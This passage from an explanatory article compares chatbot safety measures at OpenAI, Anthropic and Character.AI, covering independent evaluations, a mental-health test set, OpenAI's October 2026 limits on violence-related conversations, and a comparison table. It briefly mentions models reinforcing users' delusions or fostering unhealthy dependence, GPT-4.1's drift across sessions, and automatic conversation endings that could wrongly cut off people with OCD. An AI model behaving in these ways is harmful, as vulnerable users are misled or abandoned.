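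Other independent results are better for OpenAI. Digital Trends describes a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings support the claim that the models have improved, but they don't isolate the effect of safety summaries, personality settings or notice periods.

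OpenAI has made outside checks somewhat easier with an open set of tests, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped build the tests, which cover everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. The tests assess, among other things, whether a chatbot asks the right questions. A tester would still need repeated sessions with the same user to detect drift like GPT-4.1's.

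On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits, including restrictions on practical information about weapons for users under 18, even when a question seems harmless. For users of any age, ChatGPT may automatically end a conversation that shows persistent preoccupation with violence, and OpenAI may suspend accounts that repeatedly have such conversations. OpenAI will judge a pattern instead of a single reply, as critics of content limits have asked, but it will respond with the abrupt ending that Ni and Yang warn about. Some people with OCD have unwanted thoughts about hurting others that horrify them. If ChatGPT mistook their fear for intent, ending the conversation could seem to confirm that fear. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months.

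The table sets out what each company tries to keep steady and what it allows to change.

| Company | Kept steady | Allowed to change | Main risk reduced | Main risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Top-ranked rules, mental-health tests for new models, short-term notes on danger | The model, its default tone and each user's settings | A safeguard disappears with a new model or a new chat | OpenAI writes the standard, and slow harm may leave no note |
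| Anthropic | A written character, helpline banners and stored weights | The models that users can choose | Claude is pulled out of character, or a model is lost for good | Users generally have to move to a new model |
| Character.AI | A ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 | Creative features and age checks | Minors come to depend on a character | Errors about age, and distress among teenagers who lose a companion |
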